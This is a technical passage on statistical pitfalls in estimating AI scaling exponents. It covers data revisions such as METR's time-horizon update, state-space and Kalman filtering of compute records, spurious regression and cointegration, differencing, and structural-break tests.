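Koenig and colleagues wanted to forecast from newly released data, and an attenuated slope is right for that purpose. A researcher who wants the scaling exponent still has to correct for the attenuation. Using first releases makes this correction easier if they are all about equally reliable, because the same correction then works for every period. Equal reliability is doubtful for AI compute data, since leading developers now disclose so little.

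### Changes to AI datasets

Correcting a single compute record can noticeably change a fitted exponent. The two published estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ by a factor of about 60. Suppose the synthetic dataset has 100 models and only one record is wrong, by that same factor, for a model with 100 times the average compute. Correcting that record raises the fitted exponent from 0.141 to 0.150.

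A different weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index is that its scale depends on two models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. The index sets these models to 150 and 130, so one old unit equals about 24 points. The slope of 0.168 from the Llama families then becomes about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. It would be 11 if the lower anchor were the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which scored 1.97. Whenever a new fit changes the estimated gap between the two anchor models, every slope measured in index points changes.

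Recent scores are probably the least stable. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. This could make the models that succeed look too capable, and their scores might fall as more results arrive.

The best-documented revision is to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and moved the tests to new software. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

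| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Regressing the change in log horizon on the old log horizon for these seven models gives a coefficient of 0.26 (standard error 0.07). The coefficient would be negative if the revisions removed noise and zero if they added news. A positive coefficient means the update stretched the scale, lowering the horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones, although the two versions of GPT-4 account for much of the effect. If the stretch is unrelated to other features of the models, the slope of log horizon on log compute also rises by about a quarter. The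 estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so estimated growth is also about a quarter faster.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this comparison mixes vintages. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old values in both trends. If the new tasks would have lowered those horizons too, a consistent series would show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also mixes vintages by adding a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier analysis to the current capabilities index.

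In March 2026, METR made another change, removing an unintended penalty on steep curves from its curve-fitting code (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). This lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models.

The latest horizons may still be too long because the task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts take within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks recorded as longest are therefore probably shorter than recorded. In version 1.1, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A SIMEX correction suggests that horizons for the most capable models should be about 30 percent shorter, but METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60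 percent.

Archived vintages of this dataset are available on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which shows both versions and provides raw data and a dated list of updates. Epoch AI's compute records and capabilities index seem to have no comparable public archive, so researchers should save a dated copy of the data behind every fitted exponent.

When a dataset's method changes, Koenig and colleagues prefer to apply the new method to the old source data. If that isn't possible, they suggest testing for a break at the date of the change and adding a term for it. A term that only shifts the level would not be enough for METR's update, because the slope changed too.

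### A state-space model of compute

A state-space model can combine imperfect records by treating true compute as a hidden series. Suppose a researcher follows one developer's largest training run each year. With compute and excess loss in logs, the model has three equations:

- true compute this year = true compute last year + drift + shock
- recorded compute = true compute + error
- excess loss = a − γ × true compute + scatter

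The drift is average yearly growth, and γ is the scaling exponent. If methods improve, the third equation also needs a date term. Because each year's compute builds on the last, an analyst can check a surprising record against those from neighbouring years.

The Kalman filter processes the series one year at a time. Suppose last year's estimate of log10 compute was 25.0 with a variance of 0.16, the drift is 0.6, the yearly shocks have a variance of 0.09, and the errors in the recorded values have a variance of 0.25. This year's recorded value is 26.2.

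1. **Predict.** Adding the drift gives 25.6. Adding the shock variance gives a variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.
2. **Compare.** The record is 0.6 above the prediction.
3. **Weigh.** The gain is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the record's error variance, 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.
4. **Update.** The new estimate is 25.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 25.9, and its variance is (1 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.125.

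A more accurate record would have a higher gain and pull the estimate further from the prediction.

The loss provides a second observation of compute. Suppose γ is 0.15, the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05, and log excess loss is 0.03 higher than the third equation predicts for compute of 25.9. The filter then lowers the compute estimate to 25.79 and its variance to 0.059. Inferring compute partly from performance caused trouble when analysts did it informally, but it is legitimate here as long as the model estimates γ at the same time instead of taking it from an analyst's guess.

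Smoothing uses later records to improve earlier estimates. Suppose, ignoring the loss, that this year's estimate is 25.9 and next year's prediction is 26.5. If next year's record is 25.9, the filter lowers next year's estimate by 0.28, and the smoother lowers this year's estimate by 58 percent of that amount. The percentage is this year's variance divided by next year's prediction variance, 0.125/0.215. This year's estimate therefore falls from 25.9 to 25.74, or from 7.9 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations.

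In practice, nobody knows the drift, the variances or γ. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed records most probable. Let v be the gap between an observation and its prediction, and F the variance that the model expects for that gap. With normal errors,

log-likelihood = −½ × sum of [ln(2πF) + v²/F]

In the worked step, v is 0.6 and F is 0.5. The v²/F term becomes large when the assumed variances are too small, and the ln(2πF) term becomes large when they are too large. A computer tries different values, reruns the filter for each set and keeps the set with the highest likelihood. Estimating γ requires the sum to include the gaps for both loss and compute.

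### Successive vintages as repeated observations

Jacobs and van Norden add revisions to this framework in *Modeling data revisions* (2011). They treat each release as the truth plus a news term and a noise term, and put all the releases for a period into the filter together. Their model does not require any release to be exactly right. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) extends the approach to several estimates of the same quantity and shows that modelling the revisions together with the movement of the series can separate news from noise.

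*Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2013) treats each release as the true value minus the surprises that had not yet come to light, plus noise. Later releases lack fewer surprises. The noise in each release is unrelated to the true value but may be correlated with the noise in other releases.

These correlations matter a great deal for AI records. Suppose the prediction is 25.6 with a variance of 0.25, as before, and a database first lists 26.2 and later 25.8. If the figures come from independent sources, each with an error variance of 0.25, the filter should use both, which gives an estimate of 25.87. If the second figure corrects a mistake in the first and still has an error variance of 0.25, the filter should use only the second, which gives 25.7. If an entry stays the same through ten vintages, treating it as ten independent measurements would cut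 its error variance from 0.25 to 0.025, even though nobody has repeated the measurement.

Jacobs and colleagues also distinguish correlation across releases from correlation across time. In national accounts, new tax returns can shift the estimates for all four quarters of a year in the same direction. For AI, a new estimate of typical utilisation could likewise shift every compute estimate derived from chip-hours.

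Jacobs and colleagues' version handles several series linked by accounting identities, and they illustrate it with Swiss exports and imports. Taking logs turns the approximation C = 6ND into such an identity, so a revised token count could automatically update the compute estimate too. The R package reviser, documented by rOpenSci, implements a simpler version for one series. However, Jacobs and colleagues intend their model for routine revisions and first adjust the data for changes of method. METR's move to version 1.1 would need the same adjustment.

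### Short series and recent estimates

The filter can only separate real shocks from errors in the records by how long they last. A real jump in compute persists, while an error in one year's record disappears the next year. Errors therefore make successive yearly changes negatively correlated, since a record that is too high produces a large rise followed by a small one. If q is the variance of the shocks and s² that of the errors, the correlation is

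−s² / (q + 2s²)

With the values from the worked step, this correlation is −0.25/0.59, or −0.42. If the errors instead had a variance of 0.04 and the shocks a variance of 0.51, yearly changes in the records would still have a variance of 0.59, but the correlation would be −0.07. With 12 yearly changes, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.29, so the data can barely distinguish these cases. The difference would reach two standard errors only with over 30 years of records.

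The two cases imply very different exponents. The slope from regressing yearly changes in loss on yearly changes in recorded compute is attenuated by a factor of q/(q + 2s²). A slope of 0.023 therefore implies an exponent of 0.15 in the first case and 0.026 in the second. Data from several developers or more frequent models help distinguish the cases, as do outside estimates of the error variance. The loss series also contains information about γ, but only if its scatter does not persist from year to year, and scatter from differences in methods usually does.

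Persistent errors in compute are another problem because the filter treats them as real compute. Such errors arise, for example, when an analyst bases each estimate for a developer on the previous one.

The latest estimates are the least reliable because there are no later records to correct them. In the worked example, one more record lowered the estimate by about 30 percent. A wrong drift causes a more lasting error. Suppose growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, but the researcher keeps the drift at 0.6. With the variances above, the gain settles at 0.45, and the filter overestimates compute by a factor of about 1.5 after one year. The error eventually levels off at a factor of 2.4. If performance is measured accurately, the newest models then seem to perform worse than expected for their estimated compute.

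### Regressing on a smoothed series

One can smooth the compute records first and then run an ordinary regression of loss on the smoothed values. The slope is right on average if the smoothing uses only compute records and the right variances, because true compute then varies around the smoothed value, as with Berkson error.

The standard errors are still wrong. Neighbouring smoothed values rely on the same records, so their errors are correlated. In a long series with the variances above, errors in adjacent years have a correlation of about 0.55. If compute rises steadily, this correlation makes ordinary standard errors for the exponent about 30 percent too small. They also ignore uncertainty about the drift and the variances.

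Wrong variances bias the slope itself. Too much smoothing removes real variation in compute and makes the slope too steep, while too little leaves the slope somewhat attenuated. Leaving a control out of the smoothing step can also bias the slope, because the smoothing error may be related to that control.

A subtler bias arises if the smoother has used the loss. In the synthetic example with a date control, suppose the smoother estimates each model's compute from its record, date and loss, using the correct exponent and variances. Regressing loss on these estimates gives an exponent of 0.196 instead of 0.15, so halving the excess loss seems to take 34 times as much compute instead of 100 times. The estimates are the best available for each model, but they contain part of the scatter in the loss, which the regression attributes to compute.

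Estimating γ inside the state-space model avoids this problem. If a researcher has to work in two steps, the smoother should not use the loss, and the confidence interval should come from repeating both steps on simulated data.

### How assumed noise changes the returns to research

The assumed form of the noise also matters when researchers estimate how research effort improves algorithms. Erdil and colleagues use an equation from growth economics in which efficiency A depends on research input I:

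growth rate of A = k × I^m / A^n

The exponent m measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and n measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The ratio m/n is the returns to research. If research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually rises by m/n percent for each one percent rise in input.

Real progress is uneven, so Erdil and colleagues add random shocks to their model and consider several forms. In one, each unit of research receives its own independent shock, and these partly average out. In another, all research done at the same time receives the same shock. If m is 1 and the shocks are normal, quadrupling research input doubles the standard deviation of the total shock in the first form and quadruples it in the second. With shared shocks, periods of intense research are noisier and count for less in the fit. Erdil and colleagues report that the choice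 of form substantially affects estimates of m, n and their ratio, but they do not publish estimates under both forms side by side.

In their study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, the estimated returns to research depend heavily on the method. The program's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests that developers ran, their measure of research input, grew by 23 percent. Dividing the growth rates gives returns of about 2.4, while a maximum likelihood fit gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Returns above one would allow self-sustaining acceleration in some growth models. Only the first estimate is above one, although the second is not significantly below it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because dividing the growth rates also assumes that efficiency and research input have settled into steady growth. For US productivity, the two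 methods give similar estimates, 0.27 and 0.25.

The Stockfish fit allows for sudden jumps because the program improved sharply in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. When Erdil and colleagues excluded the jump from the fitting data, the estimated shocks looked almost normal. A series with no jump so far is therefore weak evidence of how likely one is.

All these shocks affect efficiency itself. Erdil and colleagues assume for estimation that measurement problems are already solved, so they treat an error in Stockfish's estimated efficiency as real progress or a real setback. Allowing for such errors would require an observation equation like the one for compute, and a series long enough to separate measurement error from shocks to efficiency.

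## Regressions between series that share a trend

Training compute, datasets, methods and benchmark scores have all grown or improved almost every year. Two series that keep rising will look related even if neither affects the other, and the usual significance tests don't detect this.

### Random walks with drift

A series is stationary if its average, its variance and the correlations between its values at a given distance stay the same over time. Log compute isn't stationary, because its average keeps rising. MathWorks' *Unit Root Nonstationarity*, a software manual page, gives two basic models for steady growth. In a trend-stationary series, the values scatter around a fixed line, as they do in the synthetic example. In a random walk with drift, each value builds on the last:

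this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

Such a series has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient on last year's value is one, so its shocks never fade. With the drift of 0.6 and the shock variance of 0.09 from the Kalman filter example, log compute should rise by 5.4 over nine years, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard deviation keeps growing with the forecast horizon, whereas around a fixed line it would stay at 0.5.

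### Spurious regression

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks without drift, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. A test that should wrongly find a relation 5 percent of the time found one in about three quarters of 100 trials. The slope was on average 4.5 standard errors from zero, when it should have been 0.8. They then added more unrelated inputs and repeated the regressions with period-to-period changes instead of levels.

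| Unrelated inputs | False relations, levels | Average adjusted R², levels | False relations, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The tests fail because the residuals wander too. Fifty successive values of a wandering series hold far less information than fifty independent ones, but the standard error formula treats them as independent. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that the t-statistic in such regressions grows without limit as the sample grows, so collecting more data makes a false relation look more certain.

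Drift makes the problem worse. *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* (Whelan, 2011) shows that the slope between two unrelated drifting series tends to the ratio of their drifts. When Whelan simulated 500 periods with drifts of 0.2 and 0.1, the slope averaged 2 and the t-statistic averaged 233. The same happens with trend-stationary series.

AI data include series that share a trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* plots METR's time horizons for OpenAI's models beside the company's research and development compute, and the two lines are almost parallel on a log scale. Regressing log time horizon on log compute would give a slope of about 1 even if compute had no effect, whereas the slope within single model families was about 0.45.

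A high R² does not show that two series share more than a trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) cites METR's R² of 0.98 for a regression of log time horizon on release date alone, using 15 leading models. Any other series that grew steadily over those years would fit log time horizon nearly as well. In the synthetic example, the date accounts for 75 percent of the variance in true log compute over five years and would account for 92 percent over ten. A test score that depended only on the date would therefore have an R² of 0.75 or 0.92 with log compute.

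Granger and Newbold treat a high R² with a low Durbin–Watson statistic as a warning sign. The statistic is about 2 when successive residuals are uncorrelated and near 0 when they are strongly positively correlated. They cite a regression of British consumption on other spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. In levels, it had an adjusted R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59, but in yearly changes the R² was −0.03. They recommend running the regression in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

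### Cointegration

A regression between two wandering series can reflect a real relationship if the series are cointegrated, meaning that each has a unit root but some linear combination of them is stationary. Engle and Granger, in *Co-integration and Error Correction* (1987), interpret this combination as a long-run equilibrium from which the series stray only temporarily. For log excess loss y and log compute x, the combination would be y + γx, which is stationary only if the quality of methods has no unit root of its own. Steady improvement in methods is acceptable if the regression includes the date.

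Their procedure, with the usual preliminary tests, has four steps:

1. Test each series for a unit root. The Dickey–Fuller test regresses each year's change on the previous year's level, often with the date and some earlier changes as controls. A trend-stationary series tends to fall back when it is above its line, so the coefficient on the level is negative. For a random walk it is zero.
2. Regress log excess loss on log compute by least squares and keep the residuals.
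3. Test the residuals for a unit root. If the test rejects one, treat the series as cointegrated.
4. Regress the change in loss on the previous year's residual and on recent changes in both series. The coefficient on the residual measures how fast the loss returns to its long-run relation with compute.

The ordinary critical values do not apply. With a date trend, the Dickey–Fuller statistic must be below about −3.4 in large samples, not −1.6, to reject a unit root at the 5 percent level. Step 3 also needs its own critical values, because the least-squares slope makes the residuals look as stationary as possible.

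Under cointegration, the slope from step 2 is superconsistent, meaning that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the series rather than to the square root of the length. The variance of a wandering input grows without limit and eventually far exceeds that of anything stationary mixed in with it, including classical error in the compute records. A regression in changes loses this advantage and, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out, usually leaves out the pull back towards equilibrium.

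*A Regression-Based Approach to the CO2 Airborne Fraction* (2023) applied the procedure to the yearly growth of carbon dioxide in the air. Two versions of the Dickey–Fuller test favoured a random walk, while a third suggested that a fixed trend might be enough. The test on the residuals then firmly rejected a unit root, so the paper concluded that this growth is cointegrated with emissions. There is a strong physical reason to expect that relation even without the test.

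No published study appears to have tested training compute and capability for cointegration. The closest is *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), which applies the Engle–Granger procedure to patent counts. Within each country, it tests pairs of patent series for AI, AI-enhanced robots and traditional robots. Years with no patents could bias the results outside the United States, according to the paper.

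### Tests on short series

In Engle and Granger's simulations, the best of seven tests detected cointegration 66 percent of the time when 80 percent of a deviation survived from one period to the next, but only 20 percent of the time when 90 percent survived. Deviations in AI data probably last, since a developer with good methods tends to keep them. If 80 percent survives each year, a deviation takes about three years to halve, so four years of releases would cover little more than one halving. Switching to quarterly data doesn't help much, because about 95 percent would then survive each quarter, making cointegration harder to detect than in either simulated case.

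Few models have the data needed for such a test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate. Even a larger dataset may hold less information than its size suggests. Ho and colleagues warn that several models from one paper may share innovations, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

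With so little data, failing to reject a unit root is almost no evidence that one exists. Cointegration tests can also find cointegration where there is none. *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024) cites earlier work showing that Johansen's test, a popular method that handles several series at once, is prone to this error in quite common situations. It adds that unit-root tests allow only for random walks and simple trends, so they can't identify a series that follows a smooth curve, and the analyst's choice between a random walk and such a curve becomes "a matter of belief".

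A test can even support the wrong exponent. Suppose compute follows the random walk above, methods improve threefold a year and the researcher leaves out the date. The fitted exponent then tends towards 0.27, the value at which the two trends cancel. The residuals consist of ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, plus a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.036. Over a few years, they would easily pass for a stationary series, although the fitted exponent is nearly twice the true value of 0.15.

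### Dynamic and fully modified least squares

Even when two series are cointegrated, least squares is biased in short samples if shocks to compute coincide with shocks to the loss. For example, a developer that raises money may buy chips and hire better researchers in the same year. The residuals also tend to persist from one period to the next, which makes the ordinary standard errors wrong.

Dynamic least squares adds the current, past and future changes in log compute to the regression. These terms absorb the part of the scatter in the loss that moves with shocks to compute, and the exponent still comes from the coefficient on the level of log compute. Fully modified least squares keeps the original regression but first estimates how shocks to compute and the scatter in the loss move together over time. It then subtracts that common movement from the outcome and adjusts the covariance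 for the remaining bias. Both methods need standard errors that allow for persistent residuals.

Both corrections assume a long series. With 12 yearly observations, dynamic least squares with one past and one future change leaves nine usable years to estimate six coefficients, if the regression includes the date. Fully modified least squares must estimate covariances over several years from the same few residuals. Neither correction can separate the effect of compute from that of better methods if compute and methods follow the same trend.

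Errors in the records may also be integrated, and their effect would then not fade in a long series as the effect of classical errors does. *The impact of integrated measurement errors on modelling long-run macroeconomic time series* (2017) examined this using simulations based on long historical data. Such errors did little harm to the cointegration analysis and caused only the usual attenuation when trends or sudden shifts were large, and the trend in compute is certainly large.

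### Keeping the trend or removing it

In a regression that omits the date, a strong trend in compute reduces attenuation, but it also makes the estimated slope include some of the effect of better methods. Let T be the number of years the data cover. Evenly spread dates have a variance of T²/12, so if log compute grows by g a year, the trend adds g²T²/12 to its variance. The variance of the errors in the records stays the same, so in the synthetic example the reliability ratio rises from 0.80 over five years to 0.93 over ten.

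If methods improve by p orders of magnitude a year, the fitted exponent without a date control is

γ × [var(x) + p × g × T²/12] / [var(x) + var(u)]

where u is the error in recorded log compute. The extra term in the numerator is the benefit of better methods, which the regression credits to compute. It grows as fast as the variance from the trend. The table applies this to the synthetic example, where the true exponent is 0.15.

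| Years of data | Reliability ratio | Exponent if methods never improve | Exponent if methods improve threefold a year | Exponent with date control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.095 | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.147 | 0.26 | 0.075 |

With threefold progress, the two biases cancel when the data span a little over three years, and the regression gives the right answer by accident, which could not be detected from the data. Over longer periods, the estimated exponent is too high if the regression omits the date and too low if it includes it. With ten years of data, halving the excess loss would seem to take 18 times as much compute in the first case and 10,000 times as much in the second, while the true factor is about 100.

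Under these assumptions, the true exponent lies between the two estimates once the data cover more than about three years, so both are worth reporting. The range is wide, and it can exclude the true exponent if developers with better methods also use more compute.

### Short and long differences

Differencing is another way to remove a trend. For each developer, the researcher subtracts last year's log compute and log excess loss from this year's, then regresses one set of changes on the other. Steady growth becomes a constant, and any lasting advantage a developer has disappears. Most of the useful variation also disappears if a developer that is above the trend one year is usually above it the next.

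Griliches and Hausman derived the reliability ratio that remains. In the notation here it is

v(1 − ρ) / [v(1 − ρ) + s²(1 − r)]

where v is the variance of true log compute around its trend, s² is the variance of the errors, and ρ and r are the correlations of each with its own value a year earlier. In the synthetic example, v and s² are both 0.25. If ρ is 0.8 and the errors are unrelated from year to year, the ratio is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Simply controlling for the date leaves a ratio of 0.5. The fitted exponent falls to 0.025, at which halving the excess loss would take about a trillion times as much compute.

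Longer gaps help because true compute has more time to change, while the errors contribute the same variance at any gap. If the correlation fades by the same proportion each year, a two-year gap gives a ratio of 0.26 and a four-year gap gives 0.37. But a developer with five yearly models provides four one-year changes but only one four-year change.

Griliches and Hausman found the predicted pattern in data on 1,242 American manufacturing firms from 1972 to 1977. They regressed log employment on log output. In theory, the slope should be at least one.

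| Comparison | Slope |
|---|---|
| All firms and years | 0.97 |
| Each firm against its own average | 0.64 |
| Changes over one year | 0.48 |
| Changes over five years | 0.73 |

The differences between these slopes can also show how large the error is. In the synthetic example, with a correlation of 0.8, one-year changes in recorded log compute have a variance of 0.600 and a covariance of −0.0150 with changes in log excess loss. For four-year changes, the figures are 0.795 and −0.0443. Errors add the same amount to both variances, so subtracting the one-year figures from the four-year figures cancels that amount. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance, −0.0293/0.195, gives the true slope of −0.15.

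The method requires errors that are uncorrelated over time, as does using earlier values as instruments. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, and it halves with each further year, the method gives an exponent of 0.07. Griliches and Hausman's corrected estimates for different pairs of years differed by more than chance would explain, though they note that tests on such a large sample will reject almost any assumption of this kind.

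Persistent errors partly cancel in a simple difference. If r is 0.95, the one-year ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.80. As with developer terms, differencing reduces attenuation if the errors last longer than the developer's true deviations from trend, and worsens it if they fade sooner. Outsiders rarely know which is true for closed models.

### Variation that can identify the exponent

Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of the common trend. Mertens and colleagues do this by dividing releases into three periods of nine to twelve months each. Attenuation should be mild because their models differ so much in size. They got very similar results using quarters or a smooth date trend. Methods still differ between models of the same date, which can bias the slope. Even after accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently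 as those at the 10th. If many of the efficient models are small ones distilled from larger ones, the fitted slope is too flat.

Models from one family provide the cleanest comparison because they share a release date and methods, but they can still differ in other ways. The Llama 3.1 models all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. When *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adjusted for this imbalance, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation, up from 91 percent.

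Neither comparison allows for compute improving methods by making more experiments possible. In the time-horizon study's model, progress in methods depends on experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of time horizons. If methods instead kept improving at the study's estimate of 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, the same slowdown would reduce the growth rate of time horizons by only about a quarter. Both accounts fit equally well when everything in the data rises steadily, but a lasting change in the growth of compute would help to tell them apart.

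## Structural breaks and exponents that change over time

So far we have assumed that one exponent holds for the whole dataset. A new architecture or training method could change it, and a single fit would then average two different exponents. Economists have long tested for such structural breaks. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) names three advances of the preceding fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, estimates of that date, and tests that distinguish a random walk from a trend with a break.

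### Testing for a break

The Chow test, published in 1960, applies when the researcher knows the possible break date in advance. It has three steps:

1. Fit one line to all n models and add up the squared residuals. Call the sum S.
2. Fit separate lines to the models before and after the date, and add up the squared residuals from both. Call this sum S₂.
3. Calculate F = [(S − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)], where k is the number of coefficients in each line.

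Suppose we split 100 models from the synthetic example after two and a half years. In a typical sample, S is 0.700 and S₂ is 0.608. With an intercept and a slope in each line, F is 7.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.1 only 5 percent of the time, so the test rejects a constant relation, even though the true exponent is 0.15 throughout. Noise in the compute records causes this false rejection, for reasons explained below.

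The Chow test also misleads if the researcher picks the date after looking at a plot. Even when the date comes from outside the data, Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. The usual answer is the Quandt–Andrews test, which calculates the statistic at every possible date and keeps the largest value. The largest of many statistics is often high by luck, so the critical values have to rise. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these 5 percent values for the Wald statistic, which is roughly k times F:

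| Coefficients that may change | Date fixed at the middle | Search over middle 70% | Search over middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| Two | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

The search leaves out both ends of the data because a line through a handful of points can have almost any slope. The false alarm above has a Wald statistic of about 14.5, so it would exceed even the stricter thresholds.

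These thresholds assume a large sample and inputs whose average and variance stay constant. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests for a break in a forecasting equation for US output from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under the standard theory. Hansen then used a bootstrap that keeps the real inputs, generates artificial outcomes with no break, and records the largest statistic each time. The p-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Boldea and Hall recommend always taking critical values from a bootstrap, even where published ones exist. Bootstrapping is more important for AI data than for most data, because both the range of compute and the quality of the records change over time.

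The scatter around the line may change as well. The R package *sysbreak (2026)* tests for breaks in the coefficients and the scatter together, but its critical values for this joint test assume normal errors. Casini and Perron (2018) note in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that, for series assumed to share a trend, tests for breaks also reject when nothing has broken but the series are not cointegrated.

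### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks at unknown dates. Their estimator chooses the set of dates that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. With 100 models, there are about 71.5 million ways to place five breaks, so trying them all is slow, but they use at most 5,050 different segments. The algorithm fits each segment once, then finds the combination of segments with the smallest sum.

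Choosing the number of breaks takes more judgement. Analysts can test for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on until a test fails to reject. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early, especially if the exponent changes and later changes back. They advise starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. Each extra test increases the chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1 percent significance level for each test in a sequence of five. They also describe the common rule that each segment should hold at least 15 percent of the observations.

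The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a quicker alternative:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k now counts all the parameters, including break dates. The preferred fit is the one with the lowest BIC. With 100 models, an extra parameter must reduce RSS by at least 4.5 percent to lower BIC. With 17 models, the reduction must be at least 15 percent. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, sequential tests found the right number of breaks more often than information criteria such as BIC did. One reason to be cautious about BIC is that it applies the same penalty to a break date as to an ordinary coefficient, even though the break date is chosen from many candidates to fit the data.

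### Dating a break

The estimated date is the one with the lowest RSS. A plot of RSS against the date is worth drawing, because a sharp V means that the data locate the break well and a shallow bowl means that they do not. Bai's formula for a confidence interval, in its simplest form, extends

c × σ² / (δ² × q)

observations on either side. Here σ² is the variance of the scatter, δ is the change in the slope, q is the variance of the input, and c is 7.7 for a 90 percent interval. Suppose the synthetic dataset has perfect records and a date control, and the exponent halves from 0.15 to 0.075 at the average compute of some date. The interval is then about 14 models either way, or eight months at 20 models a year. If the exponent falls only to 0.12, the interval is 86 models either way and covers nearly everything. The sample size does not appear in the formula. More models per year would narrow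 the interval in months, but further years of data far from the break would not help.

Bai's intervals are too narrow when the break is small. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed a method whose intervals contain the true date about as often as their confidence level implies, but are much wider. Hansen applied both methods to the fall in the volatility of US output in the early 1980s, a very clear break. Bai's 90 percent interval ran from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983, and the Elliott–Müller interval ran from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen recommends reporting both.

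### Drifting exponents and bent laws

An exponent need not jump. If training methods improve a little with every model, it may drift, and a state-space model can allow for this by making the exponent itself a hidden series:

this year's exponent = last year's exponent + shock

The Kalman filter then estimates the exponent's path along with the other unknowns. A break test cannot distinguish gradual drift from a sudden jump. If an exponent fell steadily from 0.18 to 0.12 over five years, separate fits to the two halves would give about 0.165 and 0.135, and with a large enough sample the test would reject a constant exponent even though there was no sudden change. Tests designed for slow drift can also handle sudden breaks poorly. Casini and Perron report that one of them can lose power as the break gets larger.

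The law itself may also bend at some level of compute, whatever the date. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for smooth bends. With one bend and no floor, it reads

R = b × C^(−c₀) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ × f)

The exponent is c₀ well below the compute level d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. With c₀ = 0.15, c₁ = −0.05 and f = 1, the exponent is 0.145 at a tenth of d, 0.125 at d and 0.105 at ten times d. The formula fits many shapes, but each bend adds three parameters, and we can't predict where a bend will occur from data below it. A wrong estimate of the loss floor E produces a similar curve, so an apparent bend may only be the result of that error.

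In data on leading models, an exponent that changes above some level of compute looks like one that changes after some date, because the largest runs are also the latest. Researchers can tell the two apart using small models trained recently. If new methods changed the exponent in 2024, small models from 2025 should follow the new exponent, whereas they would still follow the old one if the change occurs at 10^25 operations.

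### False breaks from the compute records

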